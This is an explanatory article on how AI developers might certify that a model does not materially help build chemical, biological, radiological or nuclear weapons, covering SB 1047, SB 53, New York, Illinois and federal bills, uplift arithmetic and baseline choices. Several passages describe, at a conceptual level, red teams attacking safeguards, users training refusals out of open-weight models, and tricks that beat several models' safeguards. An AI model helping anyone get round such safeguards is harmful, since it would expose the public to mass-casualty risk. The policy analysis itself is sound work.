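# Certification of non-facilitation: how an AI developer can certify that its model does not enable weapons of mass destruction

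## What the developer certifies and why

A certification of non-facilitation is a signed statement in which the developer of an artificial intelligence model declares, with evidence, that the model does not materially help anyone cause mass harm, above all through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. It is not a fixed legal term. California's legislators came closest to writing such a document into law in 2024, when early versions of a bill called SB 1047 exempted a developer from many of its duties if the developer certified a "positive safety determination" about its model. The governor eventually vetoed the bill. Today the nearest working equivalents are the risk findings in system cards, the technical reports that developers publish alongside new models.

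### How a general model could help with a weapon

Companies train these models on a very broad body of data as general-purpose tools, not as weapons software, and people use them for tax forms, computer code and laboratory protocols. The largest are called frontier models. California's current statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

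This generality makes the risk hard to isolate. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about growing a virus, in the same words. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warns that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Because of this problem, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its Fable 5 model, even though this also blocked legitimate biologists.

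A model can gather scattered knowledge, explain it at the reader's level and suggest why an attempt failed, roughly as a patient expert colleague would, but it cannot supply materials or manual skill. How much its help matters depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separates two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI's "High" level resembles CB-1. Fortune (2025) described it as meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats.

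Governments look to the developer for an answer because the developer knows most. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. It describes California's response as trusting the companies, which hold much of the relevant technical expertise, to manage the risk and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. A developer also has versions of the model during training that ordinary users never see, including what Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. It can test these before anyone outside has access, and can still decide not to release the model. The drawback is that the company best able to see the danger also earns money from the release, and most arguments about certification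 eventually return to that conflict of interest.

### The terms that the evidence uses

The central quantity is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing a harm that comes from having the model. As a formula:

uplift = P(harm with the model) − P(harm without the model)

The second term is the baseline. Suppose one would-be attacker in a thousand would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and three in a thousand would succeed if they also had the model. The uplift is two in a thousand, and the chance of success has tripled. A certificate that leaves out the baseline is close to meaningless, because someone can quote the first figure to reassure people or the second to alarm them.

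No one can measure uplift for attackers in general, so testing starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where they would need help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Staff ask what the system can do, what an attacker would do with those abilities, and which kinds of attacker are plausible. Since no developer will test a model by making the weapon, they look for abilities they can test as proxies for the harm.

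The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger duties or safeguards apply. Shah and colleagues tie each threshold to a measurable score on a set of test tasks, and they use forecasts of when a model will reach it to prepare safeguards in time. CB-1, CB-2 and High are thresholds of this kind. The developer has to set them in advance, because a company that has already seen its model's score can always set the threshold just above it.

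The developer brings all this together in a safety case, which Shah and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe. A test score is only one piece of it. If testers did not get far in the time they were given, the developer still has to argue that an attacker with a year to spend would not get far either, which is much harder to support than the test result itself.

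### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has a claim, evidence, a signatory, a recipient, a legal effect and an expiry. SB 1047 is still the best example because its drafters had to consider all six. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the bill's March 2024 version. The claim was that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had or nearly had a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and for modifications after training. The evidence was the stated basis for that finding and, if the developer made it after training, the test methods and results. The developer was the signatory and certified its pre-training finding under penalty of perjury. The recipient was a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The legal effect was relief from a list of duties, such as keeping the means to shut the model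 down completely and filing a written safety protocol.

The drafting was loosest on expiry. The committee's summary gives the determination no end date and mentions only a general duty on developers to re-evaluate their procedures and safeguards as models grow more capable. This is a gap because customers can attach new tools to a model months after the tests, and the finding may then no longer be true. By contrast, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to renew their disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, even though the statement mostly records ownership and contact details.

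A certification also needs an official recipient, without which it is more or less a press release. It needs legal effect because otherwise the developer has little reason to make the claim carefully and a regulator has little reason to contest it.

This certificate differs from one that reports compliance, though the two are easy to confuse. SB 1047 contained both. A developer that could not make the safety determination had to certify every year that it was following the bill's rules, in a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. This statement covers the company's conduct, so it can be true even if the model is dangerous. It reports on the developer's duties without lifting any. The document a developer filed after a favorable determination did lift duties, but it was also called a "certification of compliance", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee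 records.

The signatory can also be an outsider. SB 1047 would have had the state accredit third parties to certify that developers followed best practices. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year and the lead auditor to sign to certify the results. The auditor may not hold a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. These rules remove much of the conflict of interest in a self-signed certificate. But the audit is still not a certificate of non-facilitation, because the auditor attests only that the developer followed the statute's requirements, not that the model is unable to help with a weapon.

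### Whether any law offers this route today

No state law now in force exempts a developer from any duties for certifying that its model cannot help with a weapon. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, respectively. Neither adds such an exemption. All three laws let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but in California and New York this covers only incident reporting,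 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes somewhat closer. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument, so the provider can't exempt the model just by signing a statement. Systemic risk also covers far more than help with weapons.

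### Two grounds for the claim

The inability argument is that the model cannot give the dangerous help, so it does not matter who asks. The developer runs its tests, the model scores below the threshold, and the developer concludes that it needs no special safeguards. This argument is attractive because it still applies if someone steals the model or tricks it into answering. But failing to find an ability does not show that the ability is absent. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer that outsiders cannot cause harm just because the developer's own testers could not, since a determined attacker may put in much more effort. SB 1047's determination rested on inability alone. The drafters even counted abilities that would appear only after outside experts had trained the model further, so a developer could not rely on its model normally refusing.

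In the safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model has the dangerous ability but claims that people who would misuse it cannot get at it. The developer trains the model to refuse, monitors what users ask, limits the riskiest uses to people it has vetted, and guards the model's files against theft. The evidence comes largely from red teams, who attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf. Shah and colleagues would give red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses, to make up for the greater effort of a real attacker. They acknowledge that red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach the dangerous ability, but that researchers do not yet have a good way to estimate the overall risk from that difficulty. The argument also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. It largely fails for an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters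 anyone can download and alter, because a user can train the refusals away and run the result without monitoring.

Developers can no longer make the inability argument for the strongest public models, at least for known weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have CB-1 capabilities. Both are the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology, and Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

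OpenAI reached the same position earlier. In *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a 2025 product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help. It made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking in the *GPT-5 System Card*. A developer that cannot rule out the danger therefore loses the inability argument, even if no one has proved that its model is dangerous. A company that has placed one model above a capability threshold will also struggle to certify inability for a more capable successor.

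Developers of weaker models can still try the inability argument, and it partly applies even to frontier models. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, although "with some uncertainty". An honest certificate for such a model would therefore have to rely on safeguards for known weapons and on inability for novel ones, with the claim about novel weapons being less secure.

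## What counts as materially enabling a weapon

Whether a developer argues that its model is unable to help someone build a weapon or that safeguards prevent it from doing so, it needs to define how much help counts. A chemistry textbook helps a poisoner a little, and so does any model that can explain the textbook. The main American statutes and bills set no numerical threshold. They use words such as "significantly" and "materially", and leave the developer to decide what to compare the help with.

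### The wording of the legal tests

Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, as summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" a "hazardous capability", with a margin for safety, before it could certify. A model had such a capability if someone could use it to bring about a listed harm that was "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform as well. For weapons, the listed harm was creating or using a CBRN weapon with mass casualties, though the summary gives no casualty threshold.

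This wording concerns what the model can do, regardless of how many people are likely to attempt an attack or whether the developer's filters would stop them. It also concerns how difficult an attack is rather than how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a model cuts a two-year project to six months for someone who would have succeeded anyway. The capability is arguably hazardous because the attack would have been harder without the model, even though the person's eventual chance of success is unchanged.

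California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on or release of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is that the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. Because the test is risk, which depends on users and safeguards as well as on the model, a developer whose model is dangerous can still argue that the risk is small.

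"Expert-level" is an odd choice because it describes the quality of the help rather than its effect on the recipient. Expert-level help may add little to what an expert can already do, while a beginner might gain a great deal from patient guidance that any competent laboratory technician could give. A developer could argue that such guidance falls outside the definition.

SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The exclusion was added late, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents'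 concerns. Another of those changes folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

New York's enacted law, in the text from the New York State Senate, has the same harm test and exclusion almost word for word. The bill as introduced in the New York State Legislature was different. It covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's model. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to do so. This wording, which the enacted law does not contain, is probably the closest any of these texts has come to defining uplift.

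The July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California's definition, including its exclusion for public information, but adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to committee on July 23. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), reports that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill and that her original co-lead, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new version.

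Only one of these bills, the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), uses the word "uplift". It would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of learning that a model has certain capabilities. These include any that could "materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of a CBRN or explosive weapon "by providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities" at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks. The bill does not define uplift, but because it mentions speed, it covers a model that shortens a two-year project to six months, a change that a simple before-and-after comparison of success rates would miss.

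Anthropic has reportedly drafted a bill with a much higher threshold. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm on the same scale as in SB 53. If a model slightly improves every future attacker's odds, the risk is material on most readings but hardly imminent.

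### From uplift to expected harm

The uplift formula needs three labels before anyone can use it: the class of actor, the time allowed and the baseline. For an actor of class *a* working for a time *t*, with baseline *B*:

uplift(a, t, B) = P(success with the model) − P(success with B alone)

The time limit matters in cases like the shortened project, where the uplift could be large over one year but is zero over ten.

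Uplift describes a single attempt, while a regulator cares about the harm to everyone. To get from one to the other, let N be the number of attempts a year by each class and H the deaths from an attack of a given size. Then:

added deaths expected per year = sum, over all classes and sizes, of N × uplift × H

The following figures are invented, with one size of attack for each class to keep the sum short.

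| Class of actor | Attempts a year | Uplift per attempt | Deaths per success | Added deaths expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.1 points | 60 | 6 |
| Lone trained biologists | 5 | 1 point | 1,000 | 50 |
| Organized groups | 1 | 0.5 points | 100,000 | 500 |

The total is 556 expected deaths a year, even though the average uplift across all 106 attempts is only about 0.15 points. Organized groups account for about 90% of the deaths, although the lone biologists get twice as much uplift per attempt. A developer that studied only novices would have measured about 1% of the expected deaths. But if there were 10,000 novices a year instead of 100, they would account for more than half. Developers have no good way to count novices, and a model could also increase their number by tempting people who would otherwise have given up at the start.

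The sum has to count attacks of different sizes separately, because a model can make an attack deadlier without making it more likely to succeed. Suppose an actor has a 4% chance of killing 60 people without the model and a 4% chance of killing 600 with it. The model gives no uplift in the chance of success, but it adds 21.6 expected deaths per attempt (0.04 × 540). The statutory threshold of more than 50 people doesn't distinguish the two attacks, because both exceed it.

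### The choice of baseline

Suppose a particular kind of actor succeeds 1% of the time with a search engine, 3% with the models already public, and 4% with a new model. The new model's uplift is three percentage points over the search engine, which quadruples the actor's chance of success, but one point over the public models, an increase of a third. Both figures are correct, but a developer preparing a certificate has an obvious reason to prefer the smaller one.

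None of the legal texts names its baseline outright, but the wording usually implies one.

| Text | What belongs in the baseline | Uplift in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (March 2024) | Everything except covered models | 3 points if the public models are covered models, 1 point if they are too small |
| SB 53 and New York's enacted law | Public information from sources other than foundation models | 3 points |
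| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The same, though the weapons clause leaves room for argument | 3 points, arguably 1 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Whatever the actor would otherwise have | Probably 1 point |

The SB 1047 entry depends on the word "a". The bill's comparison was with a world without access to "a" covered model, not just the one under review, so a developer could not cite a rival's covered model as the alternative. It could still cite smaller models if they fell short of covered models in both performance and training computation.

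A baseline that moves with the market has a serious flaw. Imagine a rule that passes any model adding less than two points to what is already public. Five releases come out in turn, and each adds one point:

3% → 4% → 5% → 6% → 7% → 8%

Every one passes. The actor's chance of success has risen by five points since the rule took effect, and by seven since the days of the search engine. If 20 such actors try each year, the expected number of successful attacks goes from 0.6 a year to 1.6. This happens even if every developer measures perfectly and signs honestly, because each certificate covers one step and the steps add up:

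(4 − 3) + (5 − 4) + (6 − 5) + (7 − 6) + (8 − 7) = 8 − 3 = 5 points

If the baseline were fixed at the search engine, the same two-point limit would block the first of these releases, which is three points above it. A regulator could also set a total allowance above a dated baseline and divide it among developers. A single company can't do that in its own certificate because it doesn't control what the others release.

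Open-weight models make the problem worse because their release permanently raises a moving baseline. When a company withdraws a model that it hosts, the baseline falls back, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Whether rivals' models should count

People in AI policy call the narrower figure marginal risk, meaning the risk that one release adds to what already exists. There is a good case for using it. If an attacker can easily use another company's model, blocking the new one prevents only the extra point of risk, not all three, while legitimate biologists lose the whole benefit. A certificate that claims credit for the other two points overstates what holding the model back would achieve. A fixed baseline can even do harm, because a new model with strong safeguards might draw users away from a competitor with weak ones, and a rule that ignored the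 competitor would count only the new model's danger.

Every developer can make the same argument at once. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without any model, and a 3% chance with either or both of two companies' models. Removing one model leaves the chance at 3%, because the other is still available. Each company can therefore truthfully certify that its marginal contribution is zero, although together they have tripled the attacker's chance. Philosophers call this overdetermination, a standard problem for any test based on whether the harm would have happened anyway.

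The marginal argument also tends to treat a rival's model as if attackers could use it freely. Usually they would have to get past its safeguards first. Suppose each of several equally capable models has a 5% chance of failing to stop a particular attacker, and suppose the failures are independent. With one model on the market, the attacker gets through 5% of the time. With five, the chance that at least one fails is

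1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

A model no more capable than its rivals can still add real risk, because it gives an attacker another set of safeguards to try to get past. One trick often works on several models, so their safeguards don't fail entirely independently, and the more their failures coincide, the smaller the added risk. The added risk is zero only if the attacker could already get all the same help elsewhere.

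A developer has to test its competitors' products to arrive at the 3% figure for public models, generally without the unguarded versions that it has of its own. It also benefits from a high estimate, because its own model looks safer when the public models look more dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act includes books and websites in the baseline but not other models. Its exclusion applies only to information available "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse an output by showing that a competitor's chatbot would produce the same thing. California and New York already have this rule. It stops the chain of one-point releases, at least for information, because model outputs never enter the baseline, however many companies offer them. It also prevents the two companies from each using the other's model as an excuse.

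The boundary is unclear in some cases. A specialized program trained only on protein sequences is probably not a foundation model, since its data and outputs are narrow, so its public results would count as an ordinary public source. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, it is unclear from the text whether the forum counts as a separate source. It is also unclear whether "substantially similar form" covers a procedure that the model assembles from facts scattered across twenty papers, when only the individual facts were public. The better reading is that the exclusion does not cover the procedure, because otherwise it would exempt most of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

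The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause creates another problem because it covers "assistance that is not publicly available" without mentioning foundation models. A developer's lawyer could argue that help available from a rival's public chatbot is publicly available, so the clause never applies and the exclusion never comes up. But this reading would give the foundation-model wording in the exclusion almost no effect in weapons cases, and courts tend to avoid such readings. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes "assistance not otherwise publicly available", which leaves the question open. Repeating the foundation-model wording in the weapons clause would settle it.

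The bill also introduces a different standard for the private assessors who would review the largest developers. They would judge whether risk mitigation is good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model could pass this test while giving substantial help with weapons, if it also did enough good. Whoever makes the comparison has to use the same baseline for benefit and risk. If rivals' models reduce the new model's risk to one point, they also reduce its benefit to whatever it offers beyond them. Comparing its full benefit with its marginal risk would make nearly any release look worthwhile.

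The fixed baseline is the better main figure for a certificate because the certification system has to work for the fifth release as well as the first. The certificate should also give the marginal figure and name the rival models, since that figure better indicates what stopping a particular release would achieve.

### What a signatory could honestly say

SB 53's test uses "material" twice, since it requires a material risk of a material contribution. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines the word. Whether the one-point uplift in the example is material depends on how many people attempt attacks. If 100 people try each year, it means one additional disaster every year, which is clearly material. If one person tries every ten years, it means one additional disaster in a thousand years. A developer that certifies that its model "does not materially contribute" is therefore making a claim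 about the number of attackers in the world, which it has no special knowledge of.

The vagueness also protects the signatory. New York's law, like California's, exempts false statements about catastrophic risk that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and it is hard to show that someone was unreasonable about a word with no agreed meaning. An honest signatory would do better to give figures. It might write that, for people with basic laboratory training and six months to work, the model raises the chance of completing a specified stand-in task by no more than two percentage points over textbooks and a search engine, at 95% confidence. Readers can check that claim and dispute whether two points is too many.

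"Reasonably exclude" is harder to sign, because testing can't completely exclude a possibility and "reasonably" is ambiguous. It could mean that the developer looked as hard as a sensible company would, or that the remaining chance is low enough. A company might meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose 100 people try the stand-in task with the model's help and none succeed. That might count as a reasonable effort, but the true success rate could still be almost 3%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.97^100). Excluding a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 people.

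The margin for safety makes this requirement even stricter. If the line is two points of uplift and the margin is one, the developer has to rule out uplift above one point. It can't sign if its best estimate is exactly one point and that estimate is at all uncertain.

The two California tests also differ in how they apply to a company that has done little testing. Such a company can exclude very little under SB 1047's "reasonably exclude" test, so its ignorance counts against it. Under the "foreseeable" test, a company that has not looked for a danger can at least argue that it did not foresee it, although courts usually ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. SB 1047 therefore gave companies a better incentive to test, but it might also have left cautious developers of harmless models unable to sign the certification.

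Whether a developer can certify today's strongest models depends on how the standard is worded. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have signed SB 1047's determination for the models they treat as able to help novices with known weapons, because safeguards did not count toward it. Under SB 53, either company can say the risk is not material if it believes its safeguards work. It could say this even while reporting the same model under the AI Incident Reporting Act, if that bill became law, because the bill covers what a capability "could" enable and SB 53 covers what a model "will" contribute to.

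## How a certificate worked in law: California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it in August. The bill included the certificate for its first four months. The March version kept the procedure close to its original form, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as printed on April 8, gives the detailed wording.

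### The finding before training

Before training a covered model from scratch, a company had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination, meaning it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability. The bill did not require the answer to be yes. The procedure did not apply to copies or modified versions of existing models.

In reaching its answer, the developer had to incorporate all "covered guidance". This included guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and the new Frontier Model Division, standards from standard-setting bodies, the practices of companies with comparable models, and whatever experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognized as good practice. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody yet knew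 what would count as a best practice. Wiener had deliberately left the definition open because the field was still working out its methods. The committee accepted his aim but called the language arguably too vague. That was a fair criticism, since a company can't tell whether it has incorporated all the guidance unless it knows what counts as guidance.

If the answer was favorable, the developer filed a certification with the Division under penalty of perjury, specifying the basis for its conclusion. The Division did not have to approve it, so training could start the same day. The Division's tasks included reviewing "annual certification reports", but such a developer filed no annual report. On a literal reading, the Division therefore had no express duty to review the only document that relieved a developer of duties. The California Legislature fixed this on June 5 by changing the wording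 to "annually review certification reports".

A positive safety determination exempted a developer from nearly all of the bill's other requirements. The developer did not need a shutdown capability, a safety protocol, special protection against theft, tests after training, safeguards before release or a yearly filing. It still had to publish its prices, follow the whistleblower rules and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of a model's files counted as an incident only if the model had no positive safety determination. That exception makes sense if the model is harmless, but if the determination was wrong, the state might never learn that someone had stolen a dangerous model.

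### The path for a developer that could not certify

A developer that could not make the finding could still train its model, but first it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and implement a written safety and security protocol.

The protocol had to name, before training, the specific tests and results that would be enough to exclude a hazardous capability. This made it hard for a developer to choose the passing threshold after seeing the results. The protocol also had to explain how the tests allowed for a safety margin and for later modifications, including fine-tuning by outside experts, and give enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. It had to describe what would trigger a full shutdown. The developer had to send a copy to the Division, review the protocol every year and submit any revision within 10 business days. It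 could not begin training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

The bill gave the developer a second chance to certify after it had trained and tested the model. If the results supported a positive safety determination, the developer had to file a certificate giving the basis for the determination, the methods and the results. The certificate was due "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after initiating" public or commercial use. The bill did not specify when the 90 days began, though they presumably ran from the determination. A developer could therefore release its model up to 30 days before the state received the evidence.

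The March version applied the penalty of perjury to the certificate filed before training but not to this later one, even though the later one rested on much better evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested making the two consistent. On April 16 the California Legislature extended the penalty to the later certificate and to the yearly compliance filings.

If the model failed the tests, the developer could still release it with reasonable safeguards to stop people from using it for the listed harms and, as far as reasonably possible, a way to trace any such harm to the model and the user. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer's yearly compliance filings had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results and the risk that the protocol would not be enough.

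The bill therefore recognized both the inability argument and the safeguards argument. A model's inability freed its developer from most duties, while a developer that relied on good safeguards could release its model but had to keep filing.

### Honest mistakes and unreasonable findings

A forecast about an untrained model will sometimes be wrong. The original February version of the bill made no allowance for this, but the March version added a rule for good-faith errors. The law would treat the developer as having complied if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped.

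The 30 days ran from the end of training, so a developer that discovered its mistake on the fortieth day got no protection from the rule, however honest it had been. A sensible company would therefore have tested its model as soon as training ended, even though the bill didn't require a certified developer to test anything.

The rule also left open whether the company had broken the law by training for months without a protocol, because the rule's protection applied only under the subdivision on findings before training. The April 16 amendments largely closed this gap by declaring that a finding based on a reported good-faith error was not "unreasonable".

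An unreasonable determination did not exempt the developer from any duties. A determination was unreasonable if the developer failed to take account of reasonably foreseeable risks, or of weaknesses in its tests, and reached an inaccurate finding as a result. A risk or weakness counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the Division, or a standards or testing organization that the Institute or the Division cited.

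Under this definition, a developer was safe if its finding happened to be right, even if it had been careless. A careful finding could still fail later, because the cutoff was the model's release, not the filing. A company that certified in March could lose its exemption over a weakness that a competitor identified in August, if it had not yet released the model. The bill did not require the competitor to have published its discovery, so on a literal reading a developer could be at fault for not knowing another company's secret. A court would probably have resisted that reading, since a developer cannot reasonably foresee what a rival has kept private.

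### The limited duty exemption and its shortcut

The April 16 amendments renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so a developer could follow the protocol without first determining whether its model qualified. They also dropped standard-setting bodies and the opinions of academic and nonprofit experts from the list of guidance. On June 5, legislators replaced "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance", which they specified does not mean full or practical certainty. They also limited covered models to those whose training computation would cost more than $100 million.

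Every version with the certificate had a shortcut for weaker models. Under the March wording, a developer could make the finding if its model would score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and had no greater general capability. The comparison model could be a model outside the bill's coverage that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model that already had a positive safety determination. In practice, a handful of frontier companies would have had to argue that their models were harmless without using a comparison model, while developers of weaker models could have relied on one.

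The benchmarks measured general performance, but a model can be mediocre in general and still be good at biology. A model trained heavily on virology papers might score below an exempt model in law, history, programming and every other field on the list, yet be much more useful to someone trying to grow a virus. The shortcut would have exempted it unless the finding was unreasonable. One mistake could also have led to others, because if the developer of the first exempt model had missed a dangerous ability, every weaker model could have been exempted by comparison with it.

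For honest companies, however, the same rule could be too strict. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks, and a slightly weaker model has a 10% chance of beating the comparison model on each one by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that it scores lower on all of them is only

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

The June 5 amendments made the shortcut harder to follow. They removed the passage on benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, but the shortcut still referred to the benchmarks relevant under that definition. The Division would have had until July 1, 2026 to issue guidance on which ones to use.

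They also changed the baseline. A capability was now hazardous if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Exempt models were now part of the baseline, so a new model's help counted only if it went significantly beyond theirs. This brought back the problem that a long series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last, could all pass. It also made the definitions circular, because a model qualified for the exemption by lacking a hazardous capability, and whether a capability was hazardous depended on which models qualified.

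### One developer on both paths

Suppose the March version had become law. A hypothetical company, Alder, plans to train a covered model from April 1 to July 15, 2025, and release it on September 15. A competitor's slightly stronger model already has a positive safety determination.

| Date in 2025 | Alder certifies before training | Alder cannot certify before training |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Files its finding and the basis for it under penalty of perjury | Concludes that it can't make the finding |
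| April 1, training starts | Has nothing more to do | Has security, a shutdown capability and a protocol in place, and has sent the Division a copy |
| July 15, training ends | Has 30 days to report a good-faith error | Starts the tests named in the protocol |
| August 14 | Reaches the last day to report an error | Continues testing |
| September 1 | Has nothing more to do | Makes a positive safety determination, if the results allow it |
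| September 15, release | Needs no safeguards | Needs safeguards only if the tests went badly |
| October 15 | Has nothing to file | Reaches the deadline for its certificate, or owes yearly compliance filings if it could not certify |

The October 15 deadline is 30 days after release. If the 90-day limit runs from the determination, it would not expire until November 30, so the October 15 deadline applies.

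Suppose Alder took the first path, and on July 28 its staff discover that the new model beats the competitor's on two chemistry benchmarks, which means the March filing was wrong. If Alder tells the Division by August 14 and stops operating the model, the law treats the filing as an honest mistake. Alder then has to build the shutdown capability and write the protocol it skipped before it can run the tests and try to certify again. It will probably miss its September release.

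If the staff don't notice until October, the deadline for reporting has passed. If another developer had identified the danger that Alder missed by September 15, Alder's finding was unreasonable, and Alder has been breaking the law since April 1, when it started training without a protocol. If nobody had, the mistaken exemption seems to stay in place, because the bill had no procedure for revoking it.

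### The dispute over certifying before testing

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer could not train a model before making a finding that depended on testing the trained model. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this misread the bill, which required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make the finding. A developer that determined it could not was still allowed to train its model under the protocol. The committee expected most developers to be unable to make the finding before training.

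The committee was right about the text, but its reply meant the early certificate would have played only a small role. Hardly any frontier company could have signed it honestly, because there was nothing yet to test. Its main users would have been companies behind the frontier that took the shortcut.

The objection continued after a change to the text in April made the finding optional. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, quotes the June wording in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* and complains that anyone developing a covered model "must affirm" that it has no hazardous capability.

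CalChamber also objected that developers faced liability for failing to foresee and block any conceivably harmful use, which Chamber of Progress called an impossible exercise in imagination. Both groups overstated the certificate's scope. It covered whether the model could enable a short list of disasters, not what each customer would do with it. A developer could test whether the model helped with nerve agents without predicting every app that someone might build.

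Even so, the critics had two good arguments against the bill. Its list of disasters ended with other threats of "comparable severity", which no test plan can cover completely. The developer also had to account for modifications made after training by any means, including new tools, and nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet.

The third objection was to perjury. CalChamber argued that developers would have to swear to a degree of certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Chamber of Progress pointed out that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. It also quoted an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, in which an attacker who writes poor English has a model draft a convincing email, uses the email to steal passwords and breaks into a wastewater plant. Ball warned that the model's developer might face a perjury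 investigation.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replied that critics had exaggerated both how much certainty the bill required and the danger of prison. Opponents claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, when the bill required only reasonable assurance and expressly ruled out full or practical certainty as the standard. This is a good answer to complaints made after June 5, but a weaker one to CalChamber, which wrote in April about the words "reasonably exclude the possibility". Those words did not demand proof either, but the bill did not yet have a definition limiting how much certainty they required.

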